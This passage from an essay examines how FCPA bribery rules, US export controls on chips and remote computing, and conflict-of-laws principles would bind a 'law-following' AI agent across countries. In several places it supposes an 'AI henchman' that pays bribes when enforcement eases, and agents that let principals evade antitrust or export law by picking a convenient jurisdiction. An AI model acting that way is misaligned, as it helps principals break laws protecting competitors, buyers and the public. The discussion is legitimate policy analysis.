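A later administration can prosecute bribes that companies paid under an earlier one. The usual time limit for an FCPA bribery charge is five years, and a court can suspend it for up to three more while prosecutors wait for evidence from abroad. The limit for a bribe paid in June 2025 would therefore expire in June 2030, or as late as 2033, after a new president takes office in January 2029. California's attorney general warned companies in April 2025 that the state could sue over foreign bribery under its unfair competition law. Britain, France and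 Switzerland formed an anti-corruption taskforce in March 2025.

An AI henchman would have lowered its estimate of the penalty in February 2025 and become more willing to pay bribes. Whether a law-following AI should consider enforcement policy at all is a separate question. An issuer or domestic concern that wants to know how the Justice Department sees a particular deal can describe it to the department, which is a better source than the guidelines. Under the Act, the department must reply within 30 days, and a favourable opinion creates a presumption that the deal is lawful. A good AI agent that was unsure about a payment could suggest requesting an opinion.

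### Whether business and bribes moved elsewhere

American companies have long complained that the Act makes them lose contracts to competitors who bribe. A Senate committee accepted this in 1998, after the United States and 32 other countries had signed an anti-bribery convention under the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. China and India have not joined the convention. Researchers have looked for shifts to competitors in both investment and bribery.

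In a 1995 working paper, the economist James Hines compared American business in more and less corrupt countries after 1977, using four measures: direct investment, capital per worker, joint ventures and aircraft exports. American activity fell sharply on all four in the countries where bribery was common. He concluded that the Act had weakened American companies without doing much to reduce bribery. But corrupt countries differ from others in many ways, and the years after 1977 included the Iranian revolution and the Latin American debt crisis, which would have put off American investors anyway.

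Shang-Jin Wei (2000) studied investment from 12 countries in 45 others. American investors avoided corrupt countries, but no more than investors from other rich countries, even though only the Americans had been subject to a law like the FCPA. This casts doubt on the idea that the Act had driven much American investment away. But Wei compared countries at one time, so the results cannot show what American companies would have done without the Act. The United States also enforced the Act only lightly until the mid-2000s.

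Hans Christensen, Mark Maffett and Thomas Rauter (2024) used that later rise in enforcement to study mines and oil fields in Africa. They compared sites whose owners were subject to the FCPA with sites whose owners were not, before and after the rise, using satellite records of light at night to measure local economic activity. Activity grew more around the sites whose owners were subject to the Act. This is consistent with less of the money from mining going to officials and more reaching nearby communities, and hard to reconcile with the idea that enforcement simply drives companies out and leaves local people worse off. The study did not observe bribes directly.

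The clearest evidence that bribery itself moves from some companies to others comes from Vietnam. Terrence Chapman, Nathan Jensen, Edmund Malesky and Scott Wolford (2021) surveyed foreign companies there using a method that lets managers report bribery without identifying themselves. Half the managers see a list of harmless business activities and say how many they have done, but not which. The other half see the same list with bribery added. If the average were, say, 1.8 in the first group and 2.0 in the second, about 20 per cent of companies would have paid bribes. After 2010, when the OECD began checking more strictly how its members enforced its anti-bribery convention, companies from countries outside the convention appeared to bribe more. The estimates are imprecise and cover only one country, but the result is what one would expect if companies that stop bribing leave an opening for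 those that do not.

The same could happen with AI. If American and European companies used law-following agents while their competitors used AI henchmen, the competitors would probably pay some of the bribes that the others refused to pay.

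## US export controls on foreign-made products and rented computing

Unlike the FCPA, American export controls apply to a product no matter who sells it. A chip can remain subject to American law after it has left the country and changed hands several times. Some products are subject to that law even though they were neither made in the United States nor shipped from there.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs these controls through the Export Administration Regulations. Most exports need no licence, but an exporter needs one to send sensitive goods to certain countries, to supply certain uses such as missile programmes, or to ship to a company on the Entity List. The list names foreign organisations that BIS considers a risk to security or foreign policy. The regulations cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country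 to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers, whether an American or a foreigner makes the shipment. The presumption against extraterritoriality is therefore little help to a foreign company. The company's better argument is usually that American law does not cover the product.

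### The share of American content

An American-made product stays subject to the regulations wherever it goes. For foreign-made products that contain American parts, BIS applies the de minimis rule. The seller adds up the value of the American parts that would need a licence if shipped to the same destination on their own, and divides it by the price of the finished product. If the result is more than 25 per cent, the whole product is subject to the regulations. The limit is 10 per cent for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, and for some sensitive goods any American content is enough.

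Suppose a German company sells a machine to a Chinese factory for $1 million, and the machine contains $300,000 of American parts that would need a licence for China. Those parts make up 30 per cent of the price, so the company needs an American licence to ship the machine from Hamburg to Shanghai. Moving its own factory would make no difference, but if it replaced $100,000 of the American parts with Japanese ones, the share would fall to 20 per cent and it would no longer need a licence under this test.

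The test also doesn't count the tools used to make the product. An advanced chip from a Taiwanese factory may contain no American parts, even though the factory could not have made it without American machines.

### Products made with American technology

The foreign direct product rules cover some foreign-made chips. The oldest rule dates from 1959, and there are now about a dozen. Under each rule, a product comes under American law only if it meets two conditions.

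One condition is that the item must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant in which an essential piece of equipment is a direct product of that technology. The equipment can be made outside the United States. If engineers in Singapore build an inspection machine from controlled American designs, and a factory in Taiwan uses that machine to test its chips, the chips can meet the condition.

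The other condition concerns the product's destination, intended use or buyer. A chip that meets the production condition may come under American law if it goes to a listed company in China, but not if it goes to an ordinary buyer in France.

The Restatement does not list the origin of technology as a ground for jurisdiction. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment made with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline, and the European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality. The United States can claim jurisdiction on the ground that it is protecting its security, which fits military technology well but consumer electronics badly. Few foreign manufacturers contest US jurisdiction, because they need American machines and spare parts.

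### A Huawei chip made in Taiwan

BIS put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, which stopped most shipments to it from the United States. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chip maker, could keep making Huawei's phone processors in Taiwan because they contained hardly any controlled American content.

In May 2020 BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule for Huawei that covered chips made to the company's own designs with American equipment. Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other companies, so in August BIS extended the rule to any chip made with the specified American technology or equipment if Huawei was a party to the sale or the seller knew the chip would go into a Huawei product.

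Take one phone processor that Huawei's design subsidiary ordered from TSMC.

| Question | The processor | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it come from the United States? | A Taiwanese company makes it in Taiwan | No |
| Is more than 25 per cent of its value controlled American content? | It contains almost none | No |
| Did specified American technology or equipment make it? | The factory uses American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of the chip | Yes |
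| Is Huawei the buyer, or will the chip go into a Huawei product? | Huawei ordered it for its own phones | Yes |

The last two answers bring the processor under American law, so TSMC needs a US licence to send it from Taiwan to China. If TSMC uses the same machines to make a processor for a Korean phone company, the fourth answer changes and the Huawei rule does not apply. Moving production to Japan would change none of the answers. TSMC could escape the rule by replacing every specified American machine, but for the most advanced processors it had no adequate substitute for some of them.

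TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in May 2020 and made its last shipments to the company that September. Huawei had provided about 14 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2019. Huawei's own revenue fell by almost 29 per cent in 2021, partly because it had sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, to a group of Chinese buyers in November 2020. Honor stayed in the same city with the same products, but it could buy American chips again because it no longer belonged to a company on the US Entity List.

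The hard-drive maker Seagate paid the first large penalty under the Huawei rule. After the rule changed in August 2020, it shipped Huawei more than 7.4 million drives worth about $1.1 billion. Its two main competitors had stopped selling to Huawei, so Seagate became the only supplier. Seagate believed that the rule did not cover its drives, but BIS disagreed because Seagate's factories used inspection equipment that met the production condition. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million. A law-following agent would have refused these sales only if it had known about the inspection equipment in Seagate's Asian factories and interpreted the rule as BIS did.

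### Extensions from 2022 to 2024

The Huawei rule depended on a list of names. BIS then wrote similar rules for whole countries and categories of technology.

- In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS applied the method to a wide range of goods bound for Russia, with stricter terms for the Russian military. Belarus followed within days. Countries that adopted similar controls of their own, such as the EU members and Japan, received an exemption.
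- In October 2022 BIS wrote three rules aimed mainly at China, covering advanced computing chips, goods for supercomputers, and a group of listed Chinese organisations.
- In October 2023 it extended the rule on advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies anywhere in the world if their headquarters or ultimate parent's headquarters were in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the rule by ordering through its subsidiary in, say, Germany.
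- In December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2024), BIS added two more foreign direct product rules and new controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The two rules concerned equipment for making chips and supplies to certain listed companies. BIS exempted some allies, including Japan and the Netherlands, from much of the equipment rule.

The exemptions for allies matter for relocation because a Dutch company that ships a covered machine from the Netherlands to China may need a Dutch licence instead of an American one. The exemption helps a seller most if the Dutch government is more lenient than the American government.

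### Subsidiaries and the Affiliates Rule

For a long time the Entity List applied only to the companies it named. A supplier could usually sell to a listed company's unlisted subsidiary without a licence if the goods were not going on to the parent. Subsidiaries are cheap to set up, and BIS had to find and list each new one.

The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the same restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties, directly or through other companies. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that listed parties' stakes are added together, so if two listed companies own 30 and 20 per cent of a third, the rule covers it. Because the rule depends on ownership rather than control, it does not cover a company in which a listed party owns 49 per cent and appoints most of the board, though a supplier who knows about such a connection has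 reason to check further.

The Affiliates Rule also widens the foreign direct product rules. In an example from Cleary Trade Watch (2025), a company meets the 50 per cent test through several listed owners, and one of them, a part of Huawei, has a tiny stake. The strictest restrictions on any owner apply to the whole company, so a foreign-made chip bound for it could come under the Huawei rule. A supplier that never discovered the stake would still be liable, because breaking the Affiliates Rule does not require knowledge.

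The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce. In return, China suspended new controls on rare earth minerals, which, like the American rules, could cover goods made in other countries. The American suspension was to last a year, but the truce was extended, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027. The rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again.

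BIS made the suspension by a formal amendment, so it changed the law itself, unlike the 2025 pause in FCPA enforcement. A supplier can now lawfully ship goods to a listed company's unlisted subsidiary if no other control applies. A law-following agent would help with such a sale in December 2026 but, if the suspension ends as planned, refuse it in February 2027. The agent could also lawfully help a listed company finish its purchases before the suspension ends.

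### Diverted chips

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied on press reports, advertisements from sellers and other indirect evidence. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in the previous three months. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

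Criminal cases confirm that diversion happens, but they show only the diversion that investigators have found. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had deceived suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million. The servers may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Singapore brought the case under its own fraud law, so it did not have to enforce American export controls.

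In a larger case, analysts took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors in October 2024 and found a chip made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. TSMC told the American government and stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company whose order matched the part. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reported that government officials had told him TSMC made more than two million such chips that ended up with Huawei. If the officials were right, this one route supplied more chips than the highest estimates of smuggling for 2024, though each was less powerful than a leading Nvidia processor.

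The law covered these chips from the start if their maker knew where they were going, because they then met both conditions of the Huawei rule. TSMC knew only its direct customer's name and explanation. Reuters reported in 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

BIS responded in January 2025 by requiring contract chip makers and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip. According to a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), they could overcome the presumption in three ways, which relied on designers or packaging companies that BIS had approved or on designers who met set criteria. In November 2026 BIS narrowed these options for designers based in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, many other countries, or five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Israeli designers cannot use the set criteria either,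 so those without BIS approval face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule makes diversion harder, but it also burdens honest designers in the affected countries.

### Renting instead of buying

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology. A company that rents computing power sends its work to a data centre and gets results back, but the chips don't move. BIS had long advised that this was not an export and fell outside the regulations, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

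A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore apparently rent them in Malaysia. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips, far beyond what their economies would suggest, as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers. The blog adds that some chips were probably also being sent on to China illegally.

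American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department began its inquiry in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The affair became a political scandal in November 2026, and days later BIS issued a rule on remote access. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule.

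### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on publication. A supplier needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that provides or will provide a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

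The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates a chip's score by multiplying the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000, and the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. The largest AI developers use well over 100,000 chips at a time, so 750 is a low limit. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, described below, would have let exporters send an individual customer up to 26.9 million units a year without a licence, or roughly 1,700 H100s, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

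Suppose a Norwegian data centre orders 20,000 H100 chips and plans to rent some of them to one of the following customers.

| Customer | H100s rented | Processing performance | Does the supplier need a licence under the new rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Norwegian bank | 1,000 | 16 million | No |
| A company based in Shenzhen | 500 | 8 million | No, because this is below the limit |
| The Shenzhen company, with 500 more at a linked centre in Sweden | 1,000 | 16 million | Yes |
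| The Singapore subsidiary of the Shenzhen company | 1,000 | 16 million | Yes, because of its parent |
| A French company training a model for the Shenzhen company | 1,000 | 16 million | Yes, because the access is indirect |
| A Shenzhen retailer that only recommends products to shoppers | 1,000 | 16 million | No, if the supplier files a report with BIS |
| A reseller that will not identify its customers | 1,000 | 16 million | Probably, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt |

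Data centres count as linked if they pool their resources through a network and work as one, even if they are in different countries. A customer therefore cannot stay below the limit by splitting a large job between them.

Holland & Knight quote BIS's explanation that the look-through rule also covers a customer that is "providing SI models to" a company from a restricted country. (BIS writes SI, for super intelligence, because an executive order replaced the term AI.) Read literally, this could include a French company that trains its own model on rented chips and later sells it to a Chinese customer. BIS may not have meant to go that far, and companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment.

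A company founded in Shenzhen may still be covered by the rule after it moves its headquarters to Singapore, even if it has no Chinese parent. Suppliers also have to ask whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer, and Holland & Knight thinks BIS is reading "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control. On that reading, the company would remain covered if its controlling shareholders had stayed in Shenzhen. If they had moved too, it would have a good argument that the rule no longer applied.

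#### Customers who withhold information

As under the FCPA, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also requires a supplier to find out how the foreign data centre checks its customers and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to answer, or cannot, the supplier is presumed to know that the data centre will use the chips in a way that needs a licence. Katten explains that the supplier can still resolve the doubt before shipping, for example by getting the information elsewhere.

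This gives an AI agent working for the supplier a clear instruction. An unanswered question is enough reason to stop and ask for a licence, so the agent does not have to work out from partial evidence whether a reseller's hidden client is Chinese. The agent would still have trouble with a data centre that answers falsely, which is part of the general problem of proving what someone knew.

#### Chips that are already abroad

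The rule also applies after a chip has arrived. If the Norwegian centre imports its chips for Norwegian customers and rents 1,000 of them to the Shenzhen company a year later, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Norway, so the operator needs a licence. This holds even if the operator bought the chips second-hand and has never dealt with an American company. WilmerHale notes that data centres run by American companies are not exempt. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient about this rule.

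Building the chips into a foreign server doesn't help a supplier escape US export controls. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier who knows of a forbidden use cannot rely on the 25 per cent test. BIS also kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so a covered chip from Taiwan stays under American law inside a server assembled in Mexico.

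Data centres that already provided large amounts of computing power to companies from restricted countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS has not said what happens to a data centre that applies in time but is still waiting for an answer. BIS will decide applications case by case. This is more generous than its policy on direct chip sales to China, which it normally refuses, although since January 2026 it has considered some less powerful chips case by case.

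Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the data centre will use them for, because BIS considers the risk of diversion high. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS each month. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without this licence, but the remote-access rule requires it to get a separate licence before renting more than 750 H100s to a Chinese customer.

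The rule regulates exports and what happens to the chips afterwards, so it does not appear to cover chips that never leave the United States. Under this rule, a provider could need a licence to rent computing power to a Chinese company from chips in Norway, but not from chips in Texas. However, American authorities can inspect a provider in Texas without asking another government.

### Doubts about the legal basis

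The 2018 Act authorises BIS to regulate exports, reexports and transfers of items. It is less clear that it authorises BIS to regulate a Norwegian company's sale of a service in Norway. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over remote access through the cloud. That support suggests BIS did not already have the power. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

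BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls. Its case is strongest for new shipments. Export law has long required licences for goods bound for a forbidden use, and a supplier who sends chips to a data centre knowing that Chinese companies will use them is exporting chips. The case is weaker when an operator imported its chips lawfully and only later signed a Chinese customer, because no chips move when it signs the rental contract. BIS relies on its definition of a transfer, which has for years included a change in use. A court might accept that argument, but it would be less likely to defer to BIS than in the past, because the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to interpret statutes for themselves.

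BIS also claims some rentals were illegal before November 2026. Since October 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to ship advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. BIS now says these words always covered a shipment to a data centre in another country if a Chinese company was the buyer or used more than half of the centre's computing power. A centre with 600 H100s, all rented to one Chinese company, would be under the 12 million limit, but on BIS's reading, supplying it without a licence would break the older rule. BIS has invited companies that made such shipments to report themselves.

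Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these claims "significant but contestable". They are hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing power was not subject to the regulations. An AI agent that checked the advice in 2024 would have had good grounds to help a Malaysian data centre sign such a customer, and BIS would now say the agent had helped break the law. Making an agent more law-abiding does not solve this, because BIS had not yet made public the interpretation that would have led it to refuse.

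### The repealed control on model weights

The November rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025. That rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with easier terms for close allies. It also contained the first export control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with enough computers can use to run it.

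According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), the control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations whose developers had not published the weights. Sending those weights to any other country would have needed a licence. BIS expected to approve applications for the United States' closest partners and refuse the rest, with some exceptions.

BIS added a foreign direct product rule for model weights. The usual test under the regulations is whether American equipment in a factory made a product. BIS treated a data centre full of controlled chips as the factory and the trained model as its product. If a Brazilian company had trained a large enough model in São Paulo on Nvidia chips, using its own data and staff, it would have needed an American licence to send the weights to its office in Argentina. Moving the training abroad would not have avoided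 the rule as long as the company used American chips.

In May 2025, just before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the control on weights stayed in the regulations until November 2026. During those 18 months, an agent that followed the published regulations would have refused to send the weights, while one that relied on the announcement would have sent them. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal does not settle which is right. The announcement seems a good reason to send them because, unlike the FCPA pause, it came from the agency that wrote the rule, which also promised a formal repeal. But a promise not to enforce a rule gives weaker protection than a repeal.

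No specific export control on model weights has replaced it. A developer can now send weights from Texas to a data centre in Dubai without that kind of licence, though it is still barred from supplying a listed company or helping with certain military uses. BIS currently tries to limit who can train powerful models by controlling access to chips.

### Whether buyers turn to other suppliers

Critics say that these rules give foreign buyers a reason to avoid American technology. If an American machine in a factory puts every chip made there under American law, the owner has a reason to buy a Japanese machine next time. Similarly, after the United States put commercial satellites under its strict arms export rules in 1999, a European manufacturer sold satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, including to customers who wanted to launch them on Chinese rockets.

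In a 2024 paper, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. When the controls came in, these suppliers' share prices fell, reducing their total market value by about $130 billion. The suppliers went on to earn less and employ fewer people. Their Chinese customers bought more from Chinese suppliers, which supports the claim that customers look elsewhere. Share prices measure what investors expected, and the study does not measure any gain to security, which was the purpose of the controls.

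Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made the same argument about AI chips. He said in 2025 that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent and called the controls a failure. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, so he has a commercial interest in opposing them. China's government has also encouraged the change by telling large companies not to buy some Nvidia chips that Washington would have allowed.

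Defenders of the controls reply that there is little alternative supply. Taiwanese and Korean manufacturers use American machines, so the foreign direct product rules cover what they make. The buyer needs a supplier that can work without new American equipment or that ignores American law, which in practice means a Chinese one. Huawei surprised many observers in 2023 with a phone containing an advanced processor made in China, but making such chips in large numbers is harder. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That is not far above the median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, and the smuggled chips were mostly more powerful.

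The rentals in Southeast Asia are also evidence for the defenders' view. Chinese companies would hardly have paid for computing power in Malaysia if equally good Chinese chips had been available at home. China had also been spending heavily on its own chip industry since at least 2014, well before the strictest controls, so those controls cannot be the only reason for its progress.

The reply is convincing for the next few years but less so over a longer period. Every new restriction enlarges the market for Chinese chips and gives their makers more money to improve them. The rental market had kept some Chinese AI developers on Nvidia's chips and software, and the November rule gives them a reason to switch.

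A buyer who switches to Chinese chips may not escape American law either. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US export regulations, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology and without the necessary licence. China objected strongly. If a Malaysian company asked a law-following agent to install Ascend chips, the agent would have to decide whether the warning was correct, even though the company would be buying a Chinese product from a Chinese company for use in Malaysia.

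## Which country's law the AI would treat as binding

When a Malaysian company asks its agent to install Huawei's Ascend chips, the agent must decide whether American law applies before it can judge the American warning about the chips. The chips are Chinese and the work is in Malaysia, so it isn't obvious that American law should count. Under Premise 2, the AI would treat an extraterritorial law as applicable to its principal's request, even after the principal has moved abroad.

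Telling an agent to obey the law does not settle which country's law binds it, because nearly 200 countries make laws and many of those laws cover foreigners. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the question open. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) criticises them for treating the law as a stable stand-in for society's values and so ignoring conflicts between legal systems.

### Servers, companies, users and affected people

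*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey that O'Keefe co-wrote, lists several facts that could decide which country's law an AI follows: where the AI operates or its servers are located; where its developer, deployer (the company that puts it to work) or user is located; and where the people its actions affect are located. The survey does not choose between these options, and it leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make the choice.

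"Where it operates" has no clear meaning for software. An agent on a server in Virginia can log in to a bank in Singapore and send money to Jakarta. The phrase has to mean either where the server is or where the agent's actions take effect, and the second is nearly the same as where the affected people are.

Suppose a company has its registration, staff, servers and customers in Texas, and its agent follows the law of only one place. The company wants to do something to its Texan customers that is illegal under American law but legal under Singapore's. The table shows which country's law the agent follows after each move.

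| The agent follows the law of the place where | The company reincorporates in Singapore | It moves its staff there | It moves its servers there | It works through a Singapore subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its servers are | American | American | Singapore's | American, unless the subsidiary has its own servers |
| its developer is (here, California) | American | American | American | American |
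| its deployer is | Singapore's, if the place of registration counts | Singapore's, if the main office counts | American | Singapore's |
| its user is | American | Singapore's | American | Singapore's, if the subsidiary's staff give the orders |
| the affected people are | American | American | American | American |

The server rule is the easiest to escape, since a customer of a large cloud provider can pick a data centre in another country from a menu. The deployer and user rules take a little more effort to escape, but a company that can open a subsidiary and hire a few people abroad can choose which country's law applies under either rule.

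None of the four moves changes which law applies under the developer rule, but the company could still switch to a developer in another country. The rule would also make an agent from a Californian developer follow American law for a bakery in Lyon, whose hygiene, tax and employment rules are French. An agent could follow its developer's home law along with others, but that can't be the only law it follows.

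Kolt and colleagues also suggest that software could work out the jurisdiction from location data, information about the user or deployer, and agreements that name the applicable law. A developer or deployer could also write rules on jurisdiction into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request. But the deployer usually writes the system prompt and the agreements, so the principal would be telling the agent which law binds the principal.

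Two companies can choose the law that governs their contract, but they cannot contract out of the Sherman Act. In *Mitsubishi v. Soler* (1985), the US Supreme Court said that it would refuse to enforce a contract that used its choice of court and governing law to take away a party's antitrust claims. An AI agent that accepted whatever law its principal named could therefore let the principal avoid antitrust rules that a US court would enforce.

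### Two laws with clear victims and two without

The affected-people rule is the only one in the table that doesn't depend on the principal or its supplier. It suits some extraterritorial laws much better than others. Suppose an agent on servers in Singapore receives four orders from a Singaporean company.

| Order | Law that counts under a server rule | Law that counts under an affected-people rule | Law that counts if the agent uses each law's own scope |
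|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with a rival on the price of pumps for Texas | Singapore's | American antitrust law | American antitrust law |
| Profile the health of people in Spain from their public posts | Singapore's | The GDPR | The GDPR |
| Bribe an official in Jakarta | Singapore's | Indonesia's bribery law | Indonesia's bribery law, and the FCPA if someone whom it binds is involved |
| Send controlled Nvidia servers to a company in Shenzhen | Singapore's | Unclear | American export controls |

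Antitrust law and the GDPR protect people in identifiable places, here the buyers in Texas and the people in Spain. Bribery mostly harms the public in the official's own country, so under the rule the agent would follow Indonesian law. It would still refuse to pay the bribe, but because of Indonesian law rather than the FCPA. An American competitor that loses the contract is arguably affected too, but if every lost sale counted, a large deal could bring in the law of every bidder's country.

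Export controls are the hardest laws to fit to a rule that chooses the binding law by who is harmed. They protect a state's security, and a buyer in Shenzhen who wants the servers is not harmed by the sale. A foreign army might one day threaten people, but they are too many and too uncertain for the rule to select one country's law.

The rule can also cover too much. An agent that publishes an article online affects readers everywhere, so it would have to follow the press laws of every country where the article might offend someone.

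### Applying each law by its own terms

In the alternative shown in the table's right-hand column, the agent never picks a country. It collects the facts of the request and checks whether they fall within the scope provision of each law that might apply. For the pumps, it considers the effect on American buyers. For the bribe, it considers who is paying, where the company is listed and headquartered, and which people are involved. For the servers, it considers how the chips were made and who will use them. The location of the agent's own hardware matters only if a particular law makes it relevant.

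Under this approach, premise 2 follows from premise 1. The agent keeps applying a law after the principal relocates, unless the principal has really moved the thing that the law attaches to. Halden, the invented pump maker from the section on bribery, was no longer in any of the classes the FCPA covers once it had completed its move to Singapore. An agent that still refused Halden's orders because of the FCPA would be enforcing a rule that Congress did not make.

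### Courts have a home country

Kolt and colleagues propose that an AI should use the established principles of conflict of laws, the rules by which a court decides which country's law to apply, to identify the right jurisdiction. These principles work well in private disputes. If a Dutch driver crashes into a shop in Germany and the shopkeeper sues in the Netherlands, the Dutch court applies German law. Courts normally apply one country's law to each issue, and that can be a foreign country's law.

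Courts treat criminal and regulatory law differently from other law. In 1825 Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that no country's courts carry out the penal laws of another, and courts still generally follow that rule. Suppose rival sellers fix prices in Tokyo and harm only Japanese buyers. If prosecutors brought the case in Texas, the judge would dismiss it if the Sherman Act didn't cover it. The judge would not need to consider whether the sellers had broken Japanese law, because Japan has its own regulator and courts.

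If a court decides that its own law does not apply, other courts can still hear the case. An AI agent has no home country, and if it considers only one country's law and finds that it does not apply, it carries out the order without a second agent reviewing it under other countries' laws. An agent that copied the courts' practice of applying their own law or none would therefore help with almost anything its chosen country had not forbidden.

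Courts do apply foreign regulatory law when their own law tells them to. In most of the EU, a court hearing a damages claim over price-fixing applies the law of the country whose market the cartel affected. In the United States, the Lacey Act makes it a crime to import wildlife taken in breach of another country's law. David McNab, who ran a lobster fleet, was sentenced under the Act to about eight years in prison, partly for importing lobsters that didn't meet Honduran rules on size and packaging. Honduras's attorney general later said that one of the rules had been invalid, but in 2003 an appeals court upheld the convictions, relying on what Honduran officials had told the trial court. The content of Honduran law was still in dispute after the trial, even though the American judges had the help of lawyers and Honduran witnesses. An agent that checks the laws of 30 countries before sending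 a marketing email would often face such doubts.

### Laws that claim the whole world

An agent that accepts every country's own account of how far its law extends will accept some very broad claims. Thailand punishes insults to its king with three to 15 years in prison. Its Penal Code classes this as a national security offence and covers such offences even when foreigners commit them abroad. In 2011 a Thai court imprisoned Joe Gordon, a Thai-born American, because he had posted translated parts of a banned biography of the king while living in Colorado. An agent that applied Thai law by its own terms would refuse to help an American historian write critically about the Thai monarchy, which few people outside Thailand would want.

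A developer could have the agent count only laws that rest on a recognised ground of jurisdiction, such as those in the Restatement. Protecting the state's security is one such ground, and both the Thai law and the US controls on foreign-made chips rely on it. The agent would therefore count both under a generous view of security and neither under a strict one.

Another way to choose is to look at what each law forbids. Kolt and colleagues think a well-designed AI should not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, and they suggest international human rights law as a possible standard. That standard would probably exclude the Thai law, which punishes political speech, but keep the chip rules. Kolt and colleagues also warn that an AI that picks which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of law, and this risk is greater when the laws come from many countries. Someone,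 probably the developer, would have to review the world's statutes and mark the unacceptable ones.

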